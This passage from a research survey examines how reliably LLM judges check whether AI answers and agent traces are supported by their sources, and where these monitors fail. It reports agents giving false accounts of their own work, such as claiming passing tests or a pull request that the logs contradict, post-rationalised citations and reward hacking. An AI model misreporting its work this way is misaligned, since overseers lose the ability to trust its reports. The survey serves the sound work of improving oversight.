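*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark called FACTS Grounding, which gives a model a document and a request. To rule out evasive answers, the judges disqualify any response that doesn't properly address the request. One request was for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. A response that called wind energy renewable and clean but with "some challenges too" was disqualified, although the document supported all of it.

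RAGVUE measures omissions with a separate completeness score. A language model lists the aspects of the question, and the score is the share of them that the answer covers:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{|A_{\mathrm{covered}}|}{|A|}$$

If the customer asks about a laptop and headphones and the answer covers only the laptop, its completeness is 0.5 even if its supported share is 1.0.

Because the aspects come from the question alone, this score can miss a condition that the customer didn't know to ask about. If the policy allows 14 days to return laptops but excludes opened ones, the answer "You have 14 days to return the laptop" covers the question, and one line of the policy supports it, but it will mislead a customer who has opened the box. *The Warrant Gap* has a category for such claims, which have local support but fail once the reader knows the missing condition. It acknowledges that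 its method doesn't solve the problem.

### What an average hides

Suppose a developer reports that an assistant makes five claims per answer, with a mean supported share of 0.92. That is an average of 0.4 unsupported claims per answer. If no answer contains more than one, 40% of answers contain an unsupported claim. If they all fall in answers where every claim is unsupported, only 8% of answers do. If they fall at random, the figure is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. The mean is 0.92 in every case, so a customer can't use it alone to work out how likely her own answer is to contain an unsupported claim.

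FACTS Grounding fails a whole response if any claim in it is ungrounded, rather than averaging over claims. At the same rate of supported claims, longer answers are therefore less likely to pass. If 92% of claims are supported and errors occur at random, 66% of answers with five claims would pass, but only 19% of answers with 20. In December 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed 74.2% of the time, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5 and 36.2% for o3.

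People who label a summary as faithful or unfaithful may be averaging over its sentences. Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful (supported, in the terms used here) only if the source supports every sentence, but they collect one human label for the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open-weight models label each sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether the human label correlated better with the lowest sentence label, which matches the strict rule, or with the mean. The mean correlated better for all five models on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks.

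Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models flagged a sentence. These made up 40% of the passed summaries in AggreFact-Other and 2% to 14% in the other three benchmarks. A reviewer read 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

That is good evidence that people accept some bad sentences, but weaker evidence that they average across sentences. None of the correlations exceeded 0.47, so neither rule predicts the human labels well. HaluEval is also a poor test of how annotators read, because ChatGPT generated its hallucinated summaries. Its labels may reflect how the researchers obtained a summary rather than a reader's judgment of it. In any case, if labels don't reflect single errors, a lenient judge can match them better than a strict one, which is a problem for anyone testing judges.

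### How often the judges are wrong

To choose judges for FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues compared several models with human ratings of 320 responses. The reported rates imply that 252 responses were grounded and 68 were not. GPT-5 accepted 22 of the ungrounded responses and rejected 69 of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of the ungrounded responses and rejected 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5 agreed with the human raters on 72% of the responses and Gemini on 76%. Plain accuracy is a bad measure when most examples are grounded, because a judge that accepted every response here would have agreed with the raters on 79%.

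These errors affect the leaderboard, which averages the two judges' scores. At the same error rates, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, so the leader's 74.2% may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. However, the rates can't be the same for every model. If they were, a model with no grounded responses would still score about 42%, and o3 scored less than that, though part of its low score may come from disqualified answers.

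FaithBench is harder, because it uses 75 articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. Human annotators marked the errors in ten summaries of each article. Tamber and colleagues, some of whom work for Vectara, a company that sells RAG systems, found that the best judge without these annotations was o3-mini with a high reasoning setting, which reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. When they also gave it the annotations for the other nine summaries of the same article, it reached 84.0%. This method requires people to have already annotated several summaries of the same document, so it would not help with a page that an agent has just found.

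Even with this help, the judge accepted 74 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted errors and rejected 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It also accepted 50 of another 84 summaries containing facts that were true but missing from the article. Tamber and colleagues left these 84 out of the accuracy figures because they are ambiguous. For someone checking whether a source supports an answer, however, such additions are mistakes, and a model produces them when it adds something from memory.

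Benchmark labels can be wrong too. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, 11 of which belong to a widely used collection called LLM-AggreFact. They found that 117 examples (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. They had filtered and rebalanced the examples beforehand, and they warn against applying these percentages to the full benchmarks. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, o1's macro F1 without worked examples rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck improved less, from 73.4 to 81.2, and fell from second place to fifth. With worked examples, o1 reached 88.7, the best result in the study.

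Correcting the labels probably favoured the general language models. Seo and colleagues inspected an example by hand only if at least one of four such models disagreed with its label, so any wrong label that all four agreed with stayed in the data. They left those four models out of the ranking, but the other general models may make similar mistakes.

In *DeepFact*, the main obstacle for Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) was unreliable human labels. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among the others. Most of the test claims contained a planted error. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The specialists then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable agents, changing a label when the agent had the better case. After three rounds, they judged 90.9%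 correctly.

Huang and colleagues tested automatic checkers on 621 claims labelled this way. Four tools that rely mainly on search snippets were 52.5% to 58.5% accurate. About 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been slightly more accurate. Their own agent, DeepFact-Eval, summarises whole documents and then asks detailed questions about them. It was 83.4% accurate with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

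DeepFact-Eval had an advantage on this test, because two of the three agents that proposed changes to the labels were versions of it. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, it agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time. It checks claims against the wider literature, not just the cited source, so its verdicts are more about whether a claim is true than whether the source supports it. This lets it catch a claim that accurately repeats an outdated paper, which a citation check would pass.

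The table gives both kinds of error for five of these judges. The DeepFact figures for accepted claims are estimates from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge | What it checked | Source of labels | Unsupported, but accepted | Supported, but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Whole responses (FACTS Grounding) | Human raters | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Whole responses (FACTS Grounding) | Human raters | 51% | 17% |
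| o3-mini with annotated examples | Summaries (FaithBench) | Human annotators | 19% | 13% |
| SAFE, a snippet-based tool | Claims in research reports (DeepFact) | Experts reviewing agents' evidence | About 20% | 59% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | Claims in research reports (DeepFact) | Experts reviewing agents' evidence | About 20% | 8% |

### An audit of search and research products

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited public search and deep research products as they stood on 27 August 2025, using 303 questions entered through the products' ordinary web pages. Of the questions, 168 were leading ones on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

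Language models split the answers into statements, and software downloaded the listed sources. The researchers then built two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. A cell in the citation grid C is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the support grid F is 1 if a language-model judge finds that the source supports the statement. Citation accuracy, their name for citation precision, is the share of citations that also appear in the support grid:

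$$\text{citation accuracy}=\frac{\sum C\odot F}{\sum C}$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the grids are multiplied cell by cell. Citation thoroughness divides the same numerator by the sum of F, so an answer scores 1 only if it cites every source that supports each statement. In the returns example, pages support claims in six places, and the answer cites two of them. Its thoroughness is 0.33, although its citation recall is 0.40.

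| Product | Sources per answer | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 search | 3.4 | 39.8% | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 search | 13.5 | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Perplexity search | 3.4 | 49.0% | 23.0% | 31.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| You.com search | 3.5 | 68.3% | 24.4% | 30.8% |
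| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Bing search | 4.0 | 65.8% | 20.5% | 23.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

Deep research modes usually cited sources more accurately than the same company's search mode. GPT-5 cited less accurately than GPT-4.5 when both were in search mode, so a newer model doesn't explain why OpenAI's deep research mode was more accurate. Gemini's accuracy is uncertain, since the paper gives 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

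The judge's mistakes affect all these figures. On 100 pairs of statements and sources, its verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.62. If half the pairs were supported and the judge was equally likely to err on supported and unsupported pairs, it was wrong about 19% of the time. An observed accuracy of 79% would then correspond to a true accuracy of about 97%, and an observed 40% to about 34%. The large differences between products are therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

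The last column of the table, the percentage of unsupported statements, is doubtful for other reasons. The researchers define it as a share of the relevant statements, so it shouldn't depend on how many statements are relevant to the question. Yet for GPT-5 deep research and two other systems, the percentages of unsupported and relevant statements add up to exactly 100. Perplexity's deep research figures are also hard to reconcile. Its answers averaged about six citations, three or four of them accurate, but far fewer than one relevant statement with any support. Nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that don't address the question.

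Two features of the method also make statements look less supported than they are. The judge checks one source at a time, so it marks a statement that needs two sources as unsupported. The software couldn't read the pages at roughly 15% of the web addresses, because they were missing or behind a paywall. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses an archive of old web pages to separate addresses that have stopped working from ones that never existed. Only an address that never existed shows that a model invented its source.

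*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports results for three newer models on biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Citation precision is therefore 37% if partial support counts as a failure and 84% if it counts as a success.

The results also depended on the judge. Claude Opus put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%, compared with 15.9% for a GLM judge. The GLM judge was stricter than Opus with citations from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 but more lenient with those from GLM-5.1. This might reflect a bias towards related models, which other studies have found in language-model judges, but GLM-5.1 had only 97 citations, and the judges' totals for it differ by eight.

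### When a used and an unused citation look the same

Even a judge that made none of these errors would not show whether a model used the sources it cited. In the headphones example, an assistant that reads the policy page and one that adds a post-rationalised citation can write the same answer and cite the same page. Both would then score 1.0 on supported share, citation precision and citation recall.

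This doesn't depend on how the judge works. Let a be the answer with its citations, d the documents, and f any method that scores one against the other. If the two runs have the same answer and documents, then:

$$f(a_1,d_1)=f(a_2,d_2)\quad\text{whenever}\quad a_1=a_2\ \text{and}\ d_1=d_2$$

A judge with some randomness might score the runs differently, but the difference would not depend on which assistant used the page.

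Answers from memory may sometimes be worded differently from answers that rely on a page, and a judge could use those differences to guess better than chance. It can't do this when the wording is identical. Human labels don't solve this problem, because the annotators behind these benchmarks also compared an answer with its source. A judge could agree with them on every example and still be unable to tell an assistant that relied on the page from one that answered from memory.

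## How automated judges assess a whole trace

A judge that reads the whole trace can catch problems that don't appear in the answer, which a check of the answer against its sources would miss. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling traces by hand, gives an example from HotpotQA. A group of agents answered a question correctly, but the trace contains eight wasted rounds of searching and a verification that contradicts the agent's own reasoning.

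### Records and the agent's own account

A judge can treat the queries, tool outputs and retrieved text in a trace as records, because software logs them. The thoughts, summaries and final report are the agent's own account. If an agent says it opened a store's returns policy and took the 30-day limit from it, the judge can use the log to check whether the agent opened the policy, but not whether it took the limit from there.

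*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One coding agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contains only commands that read or searched files. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed code change), but according to its log, it only looked at existing files and test results.

Judges often accept an agent's false account of its own run. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser, and had experts label whether each run succeeded. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded.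 The judge repeated this claim and marked the run as successful. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that misleading reasoning in a trace can make judges misgrade the run.

Records are useful to a judge only if they are complete and nobody has altered them. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes software that records the name, inputs and reported result of each tool call. At intervals, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the first n records T:

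$$h_n=H(T_{1:n})$$

If someone later changes one of those records, the hash no longer matches. But a hash can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking a log's completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. For the shop's assistant, this could be the web server's list of page requests.

Without a trustworthy log, a judge may be unable to verify that the run took place. *AgentVidBench* (2026) acknowledges that a judge with only the trace can't reliably distinguish a genuine trace from one written afterwards by someone who knew the answer and included all the required evidence.

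### When the judge sees only part of the run

VERITAS's judge checks whether the model's reasoning fits the retrieved pages. If a provider hides the reasoning, a judge can't make this check, though it can still compare the answer with the pages. If the provider shows only a summary, the judge may miss mistakes that the summary leaves out.

One comparison in *AgentRewardBench* suggests how much less reliable a judge can be when it reads summaries, although these were summaries of web pages, not of reasoning. When a judge built on Llama 3.3 received descriptions of how the pages changed during a run, only 52.5% of the runs it passed had succeeded. The figure was 67.7% for a simpler judge that used the same model but saw the final page's structure directly. The judges' instructions also differed, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

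In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested the extreme case, where a judge sees only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The runs came from a simulated support desk with a scripted agent that always handles refunds correctly. Software introduced a single fault into each copy of these runs, such as a skipped check on the customer's eligibility. Mohammadi mixed the 300 resulting faulty runs with 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to the reply in the original clean run.

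The judge, a model with 14 billion weights, flagged 34 to 76% of those 200 runs, depending on the type of fault. That looks like partial success, but the judge flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because it had received exactly the same text. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting the difference between the two rates:

$$\Delta=P(\mathrm{flag}\mid\text{faulty run})-P(\mathrm{flag}\mid\text{matching clean run})$$

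The difference between the share of faulty runs flagged and the share of clean runs flagged was zero for all four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones, a difference of 1.00. The difference fell to 0.69 when the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

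Even the judge that checked each step often failed to check the reply. In another 50 runs, software had added an invented promise to the agent's reply. The judge caught all eight runs that promised a voucher, but only one of the 42 with other promises. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool output mentioned a subscription. The judge went through the six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

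The judge's perfect score on the other faults also depends on those faults being artificial. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 requests, then used fixed rules and each run's final outcome to identify 13 faulty runs. The judge flagged six of those 13, along with four of the other 47 runs.

### Traces that are too long to read whole

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports 841 errors that people labeled in 148 traces from an open-source deep research agent and a coding agent. The research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens, measured with GPT-4.1's tokenizer, and the longest had 7.5 million. The coding traces were longer on average, and were too long for three of the eight models tested as judges.

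The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both the type and location of an error with 18.3% accuracy on the research traces and 5.0% on the coding traces. On location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), which follows TRAIL's scoring, defines location accuracy as the share of locations named by a judge that match a labelled error. A judge could therefore score well on location by naming a few obvious errors and missing the rest.

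Scores tended to be lower on longer traces. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current judges perform. About 42% of the labelled errors were formatting mistakes or ignored instructions, which have little to do with whether a trace is faithful.

Developers can shorten a trace before giving it to the judge. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) includes a prompt that reduces each step to the sources the agent visited and the main information it got from each. This saves space but can drop details that the judge needs, such as the returns policy's exception for laptops.

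Another option is to judge each step as it happens, without the later ones. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measured how much this affects a judge's scores on 2,849 actions from 167 runs, an average of about 17 per run. When the actions in each run were ranked by score, an action's rank with the full run visible differed by an average of 3.30 places from its rank without later context. In one run that involved heating a mug, the judge without later context gave 0.79 to a premature placement and only 0.23 to going to the microwave. Scores can evidently depend on how much of the run the judge has seen, but a change in rank doesn't prove that the score given with the full run is better.

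### Planted errors in chains of reasoning

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a step doesn't follow from the ones before it. The test used 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct and useful. A language model then rewrote one step near the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed. For example, "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x".

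In one task, the judges had to say whether a particular step followed from the earlier ones. In the other, they received the whole solution and had to find the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: fault detected | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: fault detected | Whole solution: correct step named | Whole solution: false alarms |
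|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek detected the most faults in single steps, but it rejected nearly three in ten correct steps. On whole solutions, every judge detected most faults but reported a fault in at least 40% of the sound solutions. A judge has more chances to make a mistake when it reads more steps. If it wrongly rejected 5% of steps at random, it would raise a false alarm on about 49% of solutions with 13 steps, the median length here. At the same rate, a false alarm would be almost certain in a research trace with 100 steps.

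Mittal and Arike also removed 10 to 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, a 13-step solution loses six steps. The judges still gave these solutions an average of 2.91 to 3.29, whereas GPT-4.1 gave them 2.17 when it could see the full solution and the list of missing steps. GPT-4.1's ratings are also generated by a model, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. A judge may also have filled in the missing mathematics itself without detecting that the solution had skipped it.

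The paper calls its two measures causal faithfulness and coverage faithfulness. In this report's terms, they measure step consistency and completeness, and neither depends on what the model computed. If a model calculated 15% of 80 by multiplying by 0.2, writing that step down would be faithful, but the test would count it as a fault. A model could also settle on an answer first and then write a complete, consistent solution that passes the test.

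### Judges of research agents

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on errors planted in the traces and reports of deep research agents. A language model edited one step of a trace or one passage of a report to introduce a particular failure, and two people checked each result. The benchmark has 140 examples with faulty reasoning, 132 with faulty tool use and 200 with faulty reports. A judge scores the original and the edited version separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a higher score.

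| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |

A tie counts as a failure, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean a judge did worse than guessing. A judge that gave every trace the same score would get 0%. Qwen3-32B got 0% on the reasoning examples, so it never preferred the original, probably because it nearly always gave both versions the same score. The results therefore show that one flaw often doesn't change a judge's overall score, but not that judges usually prefer the flawed version.

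Judges did better when they scored individual steps. On the reasoning examples, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But some failures, such as shallow reflection, were easier to detect from the whole trace. The comparison also pairs each flawed trace with a sound version. Someone checking real traces has no such version and must choose a cutoff score for flagging them, so these results don't indicate how many false alarms to expect.

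*AgentRewardBench* avoids this problem by comparing judges' verdicts with expert labels on ordinary runs. The most precise of its 12 judges used GPT-4o, and 69.8% of the runs it passed had succeeded. Rules written for each task were more precise, at 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one rule expected the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. The experts labelled whether the agent completed its task, which doesn't depend on whether its account was faithful.

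Newer benchmarks extend this work to other kinds of agent. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers agents that operate phones. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) uses judges to assess each step of a computer-use run, which can be hundreds of steps long, and compares their verdicts with human labels.

Instructions for scoring search agents come closer to measuring whether an agent used its sources. *Reading is not Reasoning* (2026) has the judge award up to two points for "evidence uptake" and up to two for whether the retrieved text supports the answer. But an agent could still get full marks for both with a post-rationalised citation.

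### Whether judges explain their real reasons

A judge usually explains its verdict, but the explanation may be a rationalisation. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by having five models with 7 to 9 billion weights compare pairs of document summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries had the same content in different words. The researchers changed only the labels saying whether a language model or older software had written each summary.

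In one experiment, the judges gave verdicts on summaries with misleading labels and then saw the correct labels. They changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. This fell to 5 to 22% when the judges had to collect evidence first. They wrote notes with quotations on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes.

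With this procedure, judges called 82 to 94% of the equivalent pairs ties when they saw no labels, which may have given them less reason to reconsider. But ties probably don't explain the whole improvement. Judges that considered the same four criteria without fixed notes also called ties in 71 to 84% of cases, yet changed 76 to 82% of their verdicts once they saw the correct labels.

The explanations also changed when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, using this formula:

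$$\delta(x,y)=\frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, so the vectors for the two explanations would point in largely opposite directions. That would be very surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, so the size of the effect is doubtful. The study also reports no confidence intervals and didn't test judges on traces. Still, its results are a good reason for a reviewer to check a flag against the trace instead of trusting the judge's explanation.

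### How many flags are right

Suppose the shop collects 1,000 traces, of which 100 are unfaithful. A judge catches 85% of the unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones. It therefore flags 85 unfaithful traces and 90 faithful ones. Only 85 of the 175 flags, or 49%, are right. In general, with p for the share of traces that are unfaithful, s for the share of those that the judge catches, and f for its false-alarm rate:

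$$\text{share of flags that are right}=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

This share falls as unfaithful traces become rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 traces were unfaithful, the same judge would flag 17 of them and 98 faithful ones, so 15% of its flags would be correct. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for 90% of the flags to be correct.

Testers need many clean runs to establish that a judge's false-alarm rate is low. Mohammadi's judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty and the true rate were 3.6%, only about 55% of the runs it flagged would be faulty. A tester would need about 350 clean runs with no false alarms to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

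Flags can save reviewers work even when half of them are wrong. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace and earned $12.66 per trace. At those rates, reviewing 175 flagged traces would take about 90 to 115 hours and cost about $2,200, compared with at least 500 hours and $12,660 for all 1,000. However, the reviewers would miss the 15 unfaithful traces that the judge passed.

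If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can also estimate how many traces are unfaithful in total. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies what judges miss in a deployed system, points to a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With q for the share of traces flagged:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Here the correction gives (0.175 − 0.10)/(0.85 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true share of unfaithful traces. It doesn't identify which traces are unfaithful, and it gives the wrong share if the judge's error rates on the shop's traces differ from those in the test.

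A catch rate of 85% is also optimistic for post-rationalised citations. If traces with these citations are identical to traces with faithful ones, a judge will flag both at the same rate, and only 10% of its flags will be right, the same as if it chose traces at random.

### What a judge could do besides reading

Several other checks could make judges more reliable:

| Check | What it detects | Main cost | Evidence so far |
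|---|---|---|---|
| Compare stated actions with the log | Actions that never happened | Low for simple rules, higher for prose | Tested |
| Reopen cited pages | Claims that the pages don't support | At least one page request and one judgment per claim | Tested on finished answers |
| Score claims without the agent's narrative | Unsupported claims that a confident account might hide | A second round of judging | Mostly proposed |
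| Rerun with changed evidence | Answers that don't depend on the cited source | Several extra runs per case | Tested on short tasks |
| Compare with human labels | The judge's own error rates | Half an hour or more per trace | Tested for visible errors |

Simple software can make some of the comparisons between actions and the log. Mohammadi also wrote a checker with eight fixed rules, such as requiring an eligibility check before a refund. It caught every fault of four types, missed every fault of the other two, and raised no false alarms on the clean runs. It doesn't read the reply, so it can't catch an invented promise.

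Written reports are harder to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) tested an automatic detector on real reports. The detector missed some false claims and flagged some true ones, and the paper recommends using such checks to support human review rather than replace it. In one case, an agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, but the agent filtered the output to "Checked 236 files in 144ms." The log shows that the tool ran, but that line doesn't show whether it found any faults.

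A cited page may have changed since the run, so a judge should first compare the claim with the stored text, then use the live page to check whether the answer is still current. The cost of judging grows with the amount of research per claim, as it did for DeepFact-Eval. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools and inspect the agent's environment instead of relying on the trace alone.

To separate claims from narrative, a developer would give the judge a claim and the retrieved text, without thoughts such as "I have now confirmed this", so that the agent's confidence couldn't sway the judge. Mohammadi's results suggest that the reply needs its own check, but the study didn't test one. The related procedure with fixed notes has supporting evidence, but only for summaries. Developers should still have another judge read the thoughts, because OpenAI's monitor caught far more reward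 hacking when it could see them.

Only a rerun with changed evidence directly tests whether the answer depended on the source. In a long run, an edited page may also change the agent's later searches and the documents it finds. A tester can limit this by keeping the earlier part of the run fixed, as Selvam and Ghosh did, and restarting from the step where the agent reads the page. With five runs each for the original page, the edited page and an irrelevant edit as a control, testing all 175 flagged traces would take 2,625 runs. A random sample is more practical, and it should include some traces that the judge passed.

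Human labels have the same problem if people review only what a judge has flagged. *Counsel* (2026) used this approach to save effort, and acknowledges that it favours checking whether flags are right over finding missed errors. The shop would also need to label some unflagged traces. In the example, a random sample of 100 would contain only about two unfaithful ones, so estimating the judge's misses reliably would require labelling many more traces. Labelling on that scale is slow, and took roughly 800 hours for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-use agents.

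People can label whether a page supports a claim or whether the log contains an action, but not whether an assistant answered from memory. A tester could get that last label from reruns with edited pages, then check whether the judge flags the original traces with unfaithful citations more often than those with faithful ones. Abbas and colleagues instead tested their entailment model on the edited runs. Scoring the original traces would be a fairer test because judges assess those in practice.
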